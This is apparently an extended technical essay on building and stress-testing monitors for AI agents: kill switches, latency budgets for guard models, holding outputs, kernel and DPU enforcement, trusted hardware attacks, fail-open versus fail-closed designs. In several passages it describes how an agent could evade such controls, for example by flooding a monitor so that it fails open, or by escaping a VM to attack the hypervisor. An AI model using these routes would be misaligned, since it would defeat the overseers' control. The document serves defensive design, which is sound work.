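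Software can stop an agent more selectively. Axios also describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account. It then blocks the passwords and keys that the agent needs. This also stops a script still running on the CPU if it needs one of those keys.

A firm that rents its model usually can't switch off the provider's accelerator. It can instead cut the agent's network access, as Sentry's quarantine does, and then revoke the agent's keys, end its processes and delete its scheduled jobs. Cutting the network first keeps the agent's scripts from sending more payments while staff look for the scripts.

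## How long a check may take, and what is held back meanwhile

A blocking monitor, unlike a kill switch, makes each action wait for a check, so its designer has to know how long the action can wait and where to hold it meanwhile. An agent's step takes several seconds, so a five-millisecond check adds almost nothing. A processor core could execute 40 million instructions in those five milliseconds.

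### A time budget

Most of the time in an agent's step is spent running its model. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) timed 277 steps of an agent that used GPT-5.5, and each step took 3.75 seconds on average. In the tests reported in *ChannelGuard* (2026), a single planning call to GPT-5 took about 7.9 seconds.

The table compares five kinds of check with the 3.75-second step. The last column shows how long a core would take to run about eight billion instructions, normally one second's work, if it waited for a check before each one.

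| Check | Time | Added to a 3.75-second step | Time for eight billion instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup in a circuit | 10 nanoseconds | Under a millionth of 1% | 80 seconds |
| Rule engine in software | 250 microseconds | 0.007% | 23 days |
| Small classifier | 5 milliseconds | 0.13% | 15 months |
| Language model | 1.57 seconds | 42% | 400 years |
| Person | 2 minutes | 3,200% | 30,000 years |

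The circuit's time is three clock cycles at 300 megahertz, the person's is an assumption, and the others come from measurements. An agent can wait for any of the first four checks on a tool call, although a check by the language model makes the step noticeably longer. A core would run too slowly if it waited for any of them on every instruction. Circuits such as the PUMP avoid the wait by checking instructions while the core works on others, but a software check takes far too long to be done this way.

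The rule-engine figure comes from *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), which timed two software checks over 10,000 calls per test. They averaged 110 to 256 microseconds, and 99% of calls finished within about 400 microseconds. ChannelGuard's small classifier took about five milliseconds.

These times can be much longer in a poor implementation. *Parallax* (2026) gives 10 to 50 milliseconds as typical for a somewhat larger classifier on a CPU, but its own classifier took a median of 1.9 seconds, mostly because of start-up overhead. A designer should time the whole path from request to decision, not just the model.

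Nvidia's BlueField-4 DPU divides the work according to how long a check may take. According to Nvidia, software on the DPU's 64 cores sets the network rules, and circuits apply them to traffic at the full speed of the link.

### Language models as blocking checks

A guard model's speed depends heavily on how much it writes. Chen, Hu and Wang trained a guard, unrelated to Nvidia's Sentry, that decides whether to run an action, ask the user or refuse. It took 1.57 seconds per step and wrote 78 tokens on average, including its reasons and any question for the user. On the same type of GPU, Llama Guard 3, an older and larger model, took 0.15 seconds because it wrote only about three tokens, a verdict of safe or unsafe. A monitor could save some of the extra time by acting on the decision as soon as it appears, before the guard finishes its explanation.

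*StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds per check, compared with about 0.9 seconds for two rival guards. In a standard test of agent security, it checked every tool call, an average of 4.22 per task, and the checks took up 7.24% of the total time. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the guard, but they show that a language model can check every call without slowing the agent much.

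More elaborate checks take much longer. *ToolSafe* found that a guard built as a multi-step agent took about eight times as long as a single guard model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured a similar difference for simulated robots. Per task, AgentSpec's rules took practically no time, guards that called one fine-tuned model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and a guard that used a language model to reason about every low-level action took 22.8 seconds.

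If a motor controller expects a command every millisecond, a 0.12-second check on one command would hold up the next 120. A language model could instead check the robot's goal once, and a circuit could compare each command with a speed limit.

A designer also has to plan for slow checks. Parallax's language-model check took a median of 2.1 seconds, but 5% of checks took more than 3.4 seconds. A monitor that fails closed blocks any action whose check doesn't finish in time. With a three-second limit, it would block more than one checked action in 20 just because the check was slow.

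Long requests cause a similar problem. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system designed to finish 90% of its checks within 100 milliseconds. The system rejects prompts above a length limit, 2.1% of its traffic, before they reach the GPU. If it let long prompts through unchecked, an attacker could avoid the check by adding filler text.

A monitor can avoid most of the delay by using a language model only when faster checks can't decide. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does this with fixed checks that take under ten milliseconds for a whole task. Its language model takes 1.2 seconds per call, and a typical task contains two actions that need a decision, so sending both to the model would add 2.4 seconds. Agent-Sentry sends only 3.1% of decisions to the model, which adds an average of 0.073 seconds per task.

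Asking a person unnecessary questions can add more delay than the guard itself. Chen, Hu and Wang's guard asked the user for a decision on 5% of harmless actions. If each answer takes two minutes, these questions add an average of six seconds per harmless action, almost four times the guard's own 1.57 seconds.

### Running ahead while the output waits

An agent doesn't always have to stop while the monitor decides. Designers of fault-tolerant computers face a similar question, known as the output commit problem. Suppose a server sends a payment and then breaks down. A backup takes over from a copy of the server's memory made just before the payment, so it has no record of the payment and may send it again. To prevent this, the server can keep running provisionally and hold back only its outputs until the backup has caught up. This is much faster than stopping after every change until the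 backup has a copy.

In 2008, Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Remus*, described a system that does this for an entire virtual machine, without changes to the programs inside it. It repeats four steps up to 40 times a second:

1. Remus pauses the virtual machine, copies the memory that has changed since the last round, and lets the machine continue.
2. It sends the copy to a backup computer. Meanwhile, the virtual machine's new outgoing packets wait in a queue.
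3. The backup confirms that it has the complete copy.
4. Remus releases the packets that the virtual machine had produced before the pause.

Incoming packets reach the virtual machine immediately. Remus doesn't have to copy the queue of outgoing packets to the backup, because if the server fails, the lost packets look like an ordinary network fault and the usual protocols recover from it.

Compiling the Linux kernel took 31% longer when Remus made ten copies a second, 52% longer at 20, 80% at 30 and 103% at 40. A benchmark that imitated an online shop ran at just over a quarter of its normal speed, largely because its replies waited in the queue. At the fastest setting, Remus was supposed to make a copy every 25 milliseconds, but the shop benchmark changed its memory so quickly that the average interval was 43 milliseconds. In later independent tests, da Silva, Koslovski and Obelheiro found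 that the best copying rate depends heavily on the program and that the overhead may be too high for programs sensitive to network delay.

An agent monitor could use Remus's queue without most of the copying. Remus copies memory so that another computer can take over, but a monitor only has to decide whether to release the output. The monitor would therefore avoid most of the slowdown in the kernel test, though not the network delay.

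That delay matters less to an agent than to an online shop, but it can add up. To open an encrypted connection and send a payment, a program typically sends three messages, waiting for the bank's reply before sending the next. If the monitor holds every packet for 25 milliseconds, the payment takes 75 milliseconds longer. A proxy on a DPU can open the connection without delay and hold only the finished request, so the payment is delayed only once.

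Remus also releases outputs without checking their content, so it would send a fraudulent payment. Rajasekaran, Chawla and colleagues (2018) adapted the method for security in *CRIMES*, which holds a virtual machine's packets and disk writes until it has scanned the machine's memory for signs of malicious behaviour. The scan could detect an attack on the kernel, but not that the payment tool had the wrong account number.

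*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. It makes local changes to a private copy of the data and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it checks where the data in each action came from. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but together they may leak the key.

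The researchers tested 45 risky tasks of this kind. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 before any harm took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks suited Cordon's design, so this result is weak evidence about other attacks. The time needed to undo local changes is more useful to a designer. The median was 4.17 milliseconds, which shows that letting an agent continue during a check need not make blocking it slow.

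*TomasuLLM* (2026) speeds up agents by provisionally starting likely tool calls in a sandbox before the agent requests them. The results become visible only if the agent then requests the same action and the files the call depended on haven't changed. If a call reaches outside the part of the system that TomasuLLM can track, TomasuLLM stops working ahead of the agent. An agent under a blocking monitor likewise has to stop when its next step depends on the bank's answer.

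### How much memory the queue needs

The amount of data a monitor has to hold is the arrival rate multiplied by the holding time. An 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes a second. Holding all its traffic for one millisecond takes 100 megabytes, which a DPU can easily store, but holding it for one second takes 100 gigabytes, most of the BlueField-4's 128 gigabytes of memory.

The monitor needs far less if it holds only the actions that matter. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's proposals only when they would change data or hand the task to someone else. Suppose 1,000 agents share a link, and each sends one such request every ten seconds. If a request takes up ten kilobytes, the monitor receives 100 requests a second, or one megabyte:

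| Time held | All traffic at 800 gigabits a second | 100 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 MB | 1 kB on average |
| 1.57 seconds | 157 GB | 1.6 MB |
| 2 minutes | 12 TB | 120 MB |

Even two minutes' worth of selected requests would fit in a phone's memory, but finding enough people to review them would be harder. If 100 requests were selected each second and each review took two minutes, 12,000 reviewers would need to be working at any time.

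Large uploads are an exception to these small numbers. Avlasov and Hughberg (2026) explain in *Envoy* that a proxy may have to store an entire request before it can apply a rule, because the field the rule needs may come at the end. An agent could exhaust the proxy's memory by sending many huge requests. Envoy, the program Nvidia built its proxy on, therefore limits the size of each request and can drop the ones that use the most memory. For file uploads, the firm could keep the file on its own storage and have the monitor hold only a short request to release it.

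### How much leaves before a quarantine

The same multiplication gives the amount of data that can escape when a monitor lets traffic through and cuts the connection later. On an 800-gigabit-per-second link, a quarantine that takes five milliseconds, as in the earlier example, would let out 500 megabytes, or the records of half a million customers at one kilobyte each.

The time needed to detect a problem usually matters more than the time needed to respond to it. If an out-of-band guard takes 600 milliseconds to raise the alarm and the response takes another 5 milliseconds, about 60 gigabytes can leave during those 605 milliseconds. To prevent this leak, the monitor would have to hold the same 60 gigabytes in its queue.

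Limiting the agent's network speed helps more than a faster quarantine. If the firm limits each agent to ten megabits a second, only about 760 kilobytes, or the details of 760 customers, can leave in 605 milliseconds. Even if the quarantine were instant, 60 gigabytes could leave over the original link before the alarm. A speed limit would not help with a payment, because a payment fits in a single packet.

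### When something changes between the check and the action

The facts behind the monitor's decision may change while an action waits. The monitor sends its own copy of the request, so the agent cannot alter the amount of a payment, but the approval might expire or the firm might remove the supplier from its list. The payment should then no longer go out, even though the copy still matches the request that the monitor checked.

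A longer check leaves more time for a record to change before the check ends. If a supplier's record changes once a day at a random moment, the chance that it changes is about 0.002% during a 1.57-second check and 0.14% during a two-minute review by a person. These figures don't apply to an attacker who can time the change.

According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the first dedicated study of this fault in language-model agents was *Mind the Gap* (2025). The researchers rewrote prompts, watched for risky pairs of tool calls, and combined those pairs into single tools so that the model did no reasoning between the check and the action. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with the fault from 12% to 8%. This modest improvement suggests that changing the agent's behaviour is not enough.

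A better cure is to make the check part of the action. If the firm's payment gateway keeps its records in a database, it could release the payment with a command like this:

```
UPDATE payments
SET status = 'released'
WHERE id = 4711
  AND status = 'waiting'
  AND amount = 900
  AND approval = 'valid';
```

The database treats the comparison and the change as one step. If someone withdraws the approval just before the command runs, no record matches and the payment stays where it is.

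*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of this check on a real database. In some trials, a program read the data, checked it and then wrote in a separate step, and the researchers deliberately changed the data between the check and the write. In those trials, 45.5% of attempts led to unsafe writes, the same share as with no check. The trials didn't measure how often such changes happen in practice. Checks built into the write allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions they covered.

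The researchers also compared two kinds of built-in check. One blocks the write if the record's version number has changed. It took a median of 0.10 milliseconds, but it blocked 80% of writes in which the change was harmless. In the payment example, it would block the transfer just because someone had corrected the supplier's phone number. The other, like the command above, tests only the facts named in its conditions. It took 0.19 milliseconds and blocked none of the harmless cases. However, it missed all five extra hazards that its conditions did not mention, so the firm has to include the facts that matter.

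The version check also failed in some cases when it used a version number supplied by the model, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. The monitor should therefore keep its own log of what the agent read.

A monitor on a separate chip can protect its copy of a request, but it usually can't lock the firm's database. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) therefore treats an early check as provisional and repeats it in the system that carries out the action, while that system has the relevant records locked. For the 900-dollar payment, a slow model or a person could examine the request first, and the payment gateway could confirm the approval in under a millisecond just before sending the request. The firm can't lock the bank's records, but the expiry time in a signed request limits how long an old approval can be used.

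### Queues near full load

The times so far assume that the monitor starts each check immediately. When many agents share a monitor, requests also have to wait for one another. A monitor that takes five milliseconds per check can handle at most 200 a second. If requests arrive at random and the length of the checks varies randomly, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to decision as

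W = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a check and ρ is the share of the time that the monitor is busy. With s at five milliseconds, the delay grows sharply near full load:

| Requests per second | Share of time busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10 milliseconds |
| 180 | 90% | 50 milliseconds |
| 198 | 99% | 500 milliseconds |

Raising the load by 10%, from 180 to 198 requests a second, makes the delay ten times as long. At 210 requests a second, the monitor's queue grows by ten requests every second, so after an hour it contains 36,000 requests and a new one has to wait three minutes. Agents that wait for each result before continuing would slow down and limit this growth, but scripts that send requests without waiting would not.

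A designer can estimate the capacity needed from the time budget. If each of 1,000 agents makes one tool call every 3.75 seconds, the monitor receives about 267 calls a second. Two copies of the five-millisecond classifier could handle them, each busy about two-thirds of the time. A 1.57-second guard that handled one call at a time would need about 420 copies to keep up. GPUs can process several calls together, which reduces the number of chips needed but may lengthen each check. If only 3.1% of calls went to the guard, as in Agent-Sentry's tests, 13 copies could keep up but would be almost constantly busy, so the firm would want several more.

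Decryption and inspection also use DPU capacity. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* reports that one core of the older BlueField-3 could send 6.6 gigabits of encrypted traffic a second, or 13.6 after Tetrate moved the encryption to dedicated circuits. At the higher rate, an 800-gigabit link would need about 59 such cores to send encrypted traffic without inspecting any requests. The BlueField-4 has 64 cores, which are newer and probably faster. But when Tetrate's proxy also inspected the contents of requests, the dedicated circuits increased its speed by only 11%, because the inspection still ran on the cores.

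An agent could deliberately overload the monitor by sending thousands of harmless requests. If the monitor then fails open, meaning it lets undecided actions through, the agent can get past the check. If it fails closed, the flood blocks other agents' work. The firm can reduce both risks by limiting how many requests each agent may have waiting. It can also give fixed rules and language-model checks separate queues, so that an ordinary payment doesn't wait behind a hundred long emails.

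## What has to be trusted

A monitor can be fast and well placed and still let a bad payment through because something it depends on is wrong. Suppose the small firm claims that no agent can send more than 1,000 dollars without approval, because a DPU checks every request and a hardware module signs the ones that pass. Everything that must work correctly for that claim to hold is its trusted computing base:

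| Part | What failure looks like | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | A flaw leaks the monitor's secrets, or a hidden circuit lets some requests through | A second check on a different maker's chip |
| Boot code and firmware | The monitor starts with altered software | Signed updates, and a first stage that nobody can rewrite |
| Rules and their authors | Someone types a limit of 10,000 dollars instead of 1,000 | A second person approves changes and tries them on past payments |
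| Signing keys | A thief signs payments that never passed a check | A module that never releases the key, and a quick way to cancel it |
| Attestation service | The bank accepts a forged report, or one from another machine | A list of the specific machines the bank will accept |
| People with physical access | A technician swaps the card or attaches a device | Locked racks, seals and work in pairs |
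| Source of the facts | The supplier list contains a fraudster's account | Records that the agent can't change |

Anderson required the checking mechanism to be small enough to verify completely. A comparison of an amount with 1,000 meets that requirement, but a DPU with 64 cores and its own operating system does not.

### Chips, firmware and attestation

When the monitor's chip starts, its boot code checks the firmware, the firmware loads the monitor, and attestation reports what was loaded. A flaw at an early stage undermines every later stage. For example, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone who has a chip's secret can sign a report that the chip runs the newest firmware, even if it doesn't. The secret is fixed in the chip, so an update can't replace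 it, and a bank would have to stop accepting reports from that processor.

Attestation has gaps even when no one has stolen a key. The signatures on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs lead back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, so the person checking them has to trust Nvidia. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer who rents several connected Blackwell GPUs can verify that they are in protected mode, but can't verify the software that manages the connections between them or the routes that software has set up.

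A correct report may also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine while the client checked a report from a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. If the firm used such a connection to send the bank password to its monitor, an attacker might receive it instead.

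### Rules and the facts behind them

The guarantees in *AgentKernel* assume that the rules are correct, and the paper leaves how people should write them to later work. It also relies on two language-model classifiers to decide what the agent may read and do, so their mistakes are failures of the trusted computing base too.

Many rules are incomplete when people write them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects that use coding agents. A computer could check 83% of them against file contents or system events, but only about a quarter of those named every file and command they referred to. For example, "run the full test suite before committing" doesn't give the command that runs the tests, so whoever supplies that command decides part of the rule.

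ActPlane lets the agent write rules for itself, since it has already read the project. The agent can add restrictions but can't loosen any that were in place before it started. A hostile agent could therefore write useless rules, but a 1,000-dollar limit the firm had set beforehand would still apply.

A correct rule also needs correct facts. A monitor in the kernel can learn the user's original request only from other software, as Errico notes, so the firm has to trust that software too. Hempel and colleagues try to establish where a value came from by matching it against values from trusted sources. The match fails if the agent has changed the value, perhaps by reformatting an account number. Matching also can't distinguish a trusted value from an identical one that an attacker supplied.

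For payments, the firm can keep the supplier list in a system that its agents can read but not change. It can also have an employee confirm each new account by calling a number the firm already had. The call matters because an agent might still persuade someone with edit access to change the list.

### Enforcement in the operating system's kernel

The firm could avoid a DPU and a signing module by putting the monitor in the kernel of the machine it already has. Through eBPF, Linux can load small, automatically checked programs into its kernel that can refuse a file or network operation before it happens. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that running in the kernel makes these programs harder for a compromised agent to tamper with than a check in the agent's own process.

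Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, used eBPF to enforce almost exactly the rule against sending outside messages after reading a customer file. For each listed file, a person chooses whether the agent may use it freely, may not use it at all, or may read it but then not send anything out. A model can suggest the settings, but the person decides. The third setting works like this:

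1. The system creates the agent's process but keeps it waiting while it installs the rules and reads them back. If any step fails, the process never starts.
2. The agent opens a connection to an outside server. The kernel allows this, because the agent hasn't read anything sensitive.
3. The agent reads the customer file, and the kernel marks its process as restricted.
4. The agent writes a summary to a temporary file, which gets the same mark.
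5. A second program reads the summary and becomes restricted too.
6. Either program tries to send data, and the kernel refuses, even over the connection from step 2.

The mark is one bit. A process that reads a file becomes restricted if either the process or the file already was:

new mark = process's mark OR file's mark

A process can't remove its own mark, even by starting a different program.

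Cui and colleagues ran 19 tests on ContractWarden 30 times each, and it passed all 570 runs. The tests included passing restricted data through files and between programs, and trying to send it over connections that were already open. The repetitions show that the system behaves consistently, but there were only 19 kinds of test, and its designers chose all of them. ContractWarden doesn't cover unlisted files or every type of device. It also marks whole files and processes, so it will block some harmless messages.

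On a physical machine, programs that did little except read files took 36% to 62% longer. In a separate measurement, though, the added time was only about a quarter of a microsecond each time a program opened, read and closed a file. An agent that did this 10,000 times in a task would be delayed by less than three milliseconds.

ActPlane, which also uses eBPF, was tested on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that involved an unsafe action. An unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these before the harm was complete, using rules that a model had written from the task descriptions alone. Most of the other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents or changes inside a separate service, which the kernel rules couldn't recognise. ActPlane also blocked actions in 16% of the tasks that the unprotected agent had completed safely, and few firms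 would accept that rate of false blocks for everyday work.

ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% and compilation of the Linux kernel by at most 8.4%. When it returned the rule the agent had broken, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of detected cases, compared with 31.4% when it returned only a generic error. A separate chip that silently drops packets would have the same drawback as the generic error.

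These results strongly support starting with the kernel. A kernel monitor has better information about local files than a network card, costs little and is available now. If a firm is mainly worried about an agent making mistakes or following planted instructions, a kernel monitor and a payment gateway may well be enough.

### Flaws that the agent and the monitor share

Neither ActPlane nor ContractWarden claims to withstand an attacker who takes over the kernel. That exclusion is harder to accept for agents than for ordinary programs. *ClawLess* (2026) assumes that an agent capable of complicated tasks can also mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism. This assumption seems reasonable given the exploit that Intel tested on FreeBSD, since one AI model found the flaw and another wrote the exploit.

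Isolation on one machine can fail. In 2025, the security firm Wiz disclosed NVIDIAScape, a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets containers (lightweight sandboxes that share the host's kernel) use Nvidia GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to take control of the host, including any monitor running there. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, calls such a flaw an industry-wide risk because Nvidia's code runs beneath nearly every AI workload.

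The escape is good evidence against relying on a container alone. It is weaker evidence for a separate chip, because some barriers are stronger than a container and don't need one. If each agent's container runs inside its own virtual machine, the same escape gives the agent control of only that virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues use this arrangement, so their agent and monitor don't share a kernel, though they do share a processor and the software that runs virtual machines.

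*Airlock* (2026) puts the monitor in a separate virtual machine that runs in a trusted execution environment. This is meant to preserve the rules and the audit log even if the agent has taken over both its sandbox and the host operating system. The design removes most of the host's software from the trusted computing base but adds the processor's encryption and attestation.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is the best-known case of software replacing a hardware barrier. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or use a much stronger one to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only with a metal target and other equipment in its path. In the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits stopped the beam from firing if this equipment was out of position. The Therac-25's designers left out many of these circuits and relied on software instead.

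Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced some of the accidents to software timing errors. If an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly, the machine could fire with the wrong combination of beam and equipment. In another error, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped a safety check.

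The Therac-20's software also contained the first of these errors, but on that machine it blew fuses instead of injuring patients. Its independent circuits were useful because they didn't depend on the software being right. They were also very simple, since they only had to detect the position of the equipment.

The same reasoning applies to two monitors. Suppose that a kernel monitor and a DPU each miss one attack in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss about one in a million. But if a share β of each monitor's failures comes from a flaw that they have in common, the chance that both miss is

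P(both miss) ≈ β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

where p is the chance that one monitor misses. With p at 0.001 and β at 10%, the result is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. A separate chip that runs the same proxy, takes its rules from the same file and trusts the same supplier list gives much less protection than two separate chips suggest. A payment cap in a small circuit, set by someone else, would be closer to the Therac-20's fuses.

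### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Airlock and many similar designs depend on trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken all three:

| Attack | Products | Access needed | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
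| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Physical access | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | SGX | Physical access | About 1,000 dollars | Theft of secrets, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under 1,000 dollars | Theft of Intel attestation keys and of signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop, 2026 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | One brief visit and control of the server's software | 159 dollars | Memory access and forged attestation on TDX |
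| Mior, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS | A device such as a graphics card | Memory access and forged attestation |
| Skyfall, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | None | Theft of some protected data |

Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended such attacks to current memory. They extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as up to date. With those keys, they could run work on a GPU without protection and still pass the attestation check for Nvidia's Confidential Computing. If the bank relied on such a check, it would accept a monitor that the attacker could read or alter.

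De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues made the physical part of the attack much quicker in *DDRop* (2026). They can install their device in minutes and run the rest in software. On TDX, they could make their own virtual machine pass as a trusted one, even with Intel's stronger memory protection turned on. They have published the designs, so others can build the device without repeating the research.

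The manufacturers mostly replied that they had never promised protection against someone who can open the server. Intel (2025) said this about WireTap and Battering RAM, and did not plan to register either as a vulnerability. It pointed out that an optional memory-integrity mode on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on that later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no plans for a fix. Nvidia acknowledged TEE.fail and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

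Part of the reason is that an update can't solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption on current processors with an update. AMD has issued updates where they can help. In December 2025 it fixed a flaw in its security processor's firmware, even though the attack needed physical access (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

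AMD has also responded to Mior and Skyfall, which are attacks that SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports fixes dated 12 August. AMD planned to send them to server makers in November for Skyfall and December for Mior, and server owners then have to install them. Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, though the researchers tested only one processor model.

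### An agent without hands and an owner with a screwdriver

Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop all require someone to open the server, which an AI agent can't do. They therefore matter little if the agent is the only opponent, unless it persuades or pays a person to help. DDRop would then be the most worrying of the four, because the person would need only one short visit and an agent that controlled the server could do the rest.

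Attacks through software matter much more. An agent that had escaped from its virtual machine and taken over the hypervisor could try Skyfall, and Mior too if it could also change the BIOS. AI servers already contain graphics cards. A firm would most need a monitor in a trusted execution environment after such an escape, so it should install AMD's fixes promptly. The extraction of EPYC Milan's root secret is also a software attack.

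GPUs also have weaknesses of this kind. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a software-only attack in which one program recovers the private key of another program on the same desktop or workstation GPU. The attack succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. A firm that lets its agent run code on a GPU shouldn't also handle signing keys there.

If the opponent is the machine's owner, every attack in the table matters. The small firm has no reason to sabotage its own monitor, but its bank might rely on that monitor, and to the bank, the firm is an owner who could cheat. If the firm rents a server, it is in the bank's position, because the cloud operator can open the server. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes a system that protects agents even from a malicious cloud operator.

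Keeping machines in guarded buildings makes physical attacks harder. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that these attacks require someone to install a device in the machine, which is harder in a large provider's data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in secure places. However, De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders among the ways to get access, and a locked building doesn't stop people who are allowed in. A warehouse robot doesn't have the protection of a guarded building. For such machines, manufacturers sell chips with built-in protection against physical attack, such as the Versal devices described in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

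A monitor on a DPU doesn't depend on the host processor's trusted execution environment, so none of the attacks in the table breaks it directly. But an owner can reconfigure or remove the card, and its firmware may have flaws.

### A monitor that holds every secret

If the monitor is a proxy that decrypts all outgoing traffic, it can read every password, customer record and private message that the agents send. If 1,000 agents each have one password, a thief who breaks into one agent gets one password, but a thief who breaks into the monitor may get all 1,000. If the monitor's log stores complete requests, the thief also gets the messages from previous months.

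The firm can reduce the danger by decrypting only where a rule depends on the contents. The 1,000-dollar limit requires the proxy to read requests to the bank. For most other sites, the proxy can refuse the connection without reading anything. If a thief breaks into the proxy, a separate signing module still limits which payments the thief can make. The firm can also replace passwords and customers' names in the log with fingerprints, so that a reviewer can check whether two requests used the same password but can't read it.

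### Who controls the keys and the rules

In a hardware monitor, the manufacturer signs the firmware, the firm signs the rules, and the signing module holds the key that the bank recognises. Whoever signs the firmware can in principle override the others, because new firmware could ignore the firm's rules.

If most companies buy their monitors from one manufacturer, a single mistake, stolen key or government order could change what agents everywhere may do. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and hospitals had to postpone appointments and operations. People noticed that accident at once, but a monitor update that allowed payments to one extra account would be much harder to notice.

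A firm can require its own signature on an update as well as the manufacturer's, and install the update on a few machines first. It can also write its rules in a format that works on other manufacturers' products. It could give three managers a key each and require two of them to sign any change to the rules. One stolen key is then not enough to raise a payment limit, and one lost key doesn't prevent the firm from lowering it. A second chip from another manufacturer protects against more of these failures than any procedure, but costs more.

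### Failing closed or open

A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If it fails closed, the small firm's payments wait, which is a nuisance. In a hospital, agents might order blood, pass on test results or assign beds, and nine hours without the agents could kill someone. If the monitor fails open, the hospital keeps running, but an attacker has a good reason to make the monitor fail.

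A second monitor helps with only one of these problems at a time. Suppose that each is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the other:

| Arrangement | Time per year when no action can pass | What an attacker has to fool |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 8.8 hours | That monitor |
| Two, and either may approve | 32 seconds | The weaker one |
| Two, and both must approve | 17.5 hours | Both |

The hospital would probably want the second arrangement for urgent orders and the third for large payments, so it has to choose an arrangement for each kind of action.

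Some actions can have a safe fallback between failing open and failing closed. If the classifier is down, the monitor can still apply its fixed rules, and if the approval database is down, it can still allow payments below a low limit. The DPU could store a short list of emergency actions, such as ordering blood from the usual supplier, and allow a limited number of each per hour while the main monitor is down. An attacker who crashed the monitor would then gain only those actions.

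ContractWarden keeps blocking forbidden actions when its audit log is full, so an agent can't get one through by flooding the log, though some records may be lost. The firm may prefer to stop large payments it can't record.

The most dependable fallback for a hospital is a way to order blood that doesn't involve the agent. If nurses can still order by telephone, the monitor can fail closed without stopping the delivery. The hospital has to keep that fallback staffed and practise using it, because people forget a procedure they need for only nine hours a year.

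## Testing whether a design stops what it should

A firm can check whether its monitor fails closed by unplugging it and trying to send a payment. It can test most of the monitor's other properties almost as directly.

### Eight requirements and their tests

For these tests, the firm replaces the bank with a dummy server that records everything it receives. The monitor's own log isn't enough, because it won't include payments that went around the monitor.

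| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every route out passes the monitor | Try to reach the dummy bank through each network card, USB port, GPU link and approved service | A request arrives that the monitor never logged |
| The host cannot write the monitor's rules or state | Take over the host's kernel, then try to raise the payment limit or reset a counter | Either one changes |
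| The hardware can hold outputs | Delay the monitor's decision by ten seconds | The payment arrives before the decision |
| The monitor can read the facts its rules name | Send the same 1,500-dollar payment through a tool call, a script and a program with its own encryption | Any of the three gets through without approval |
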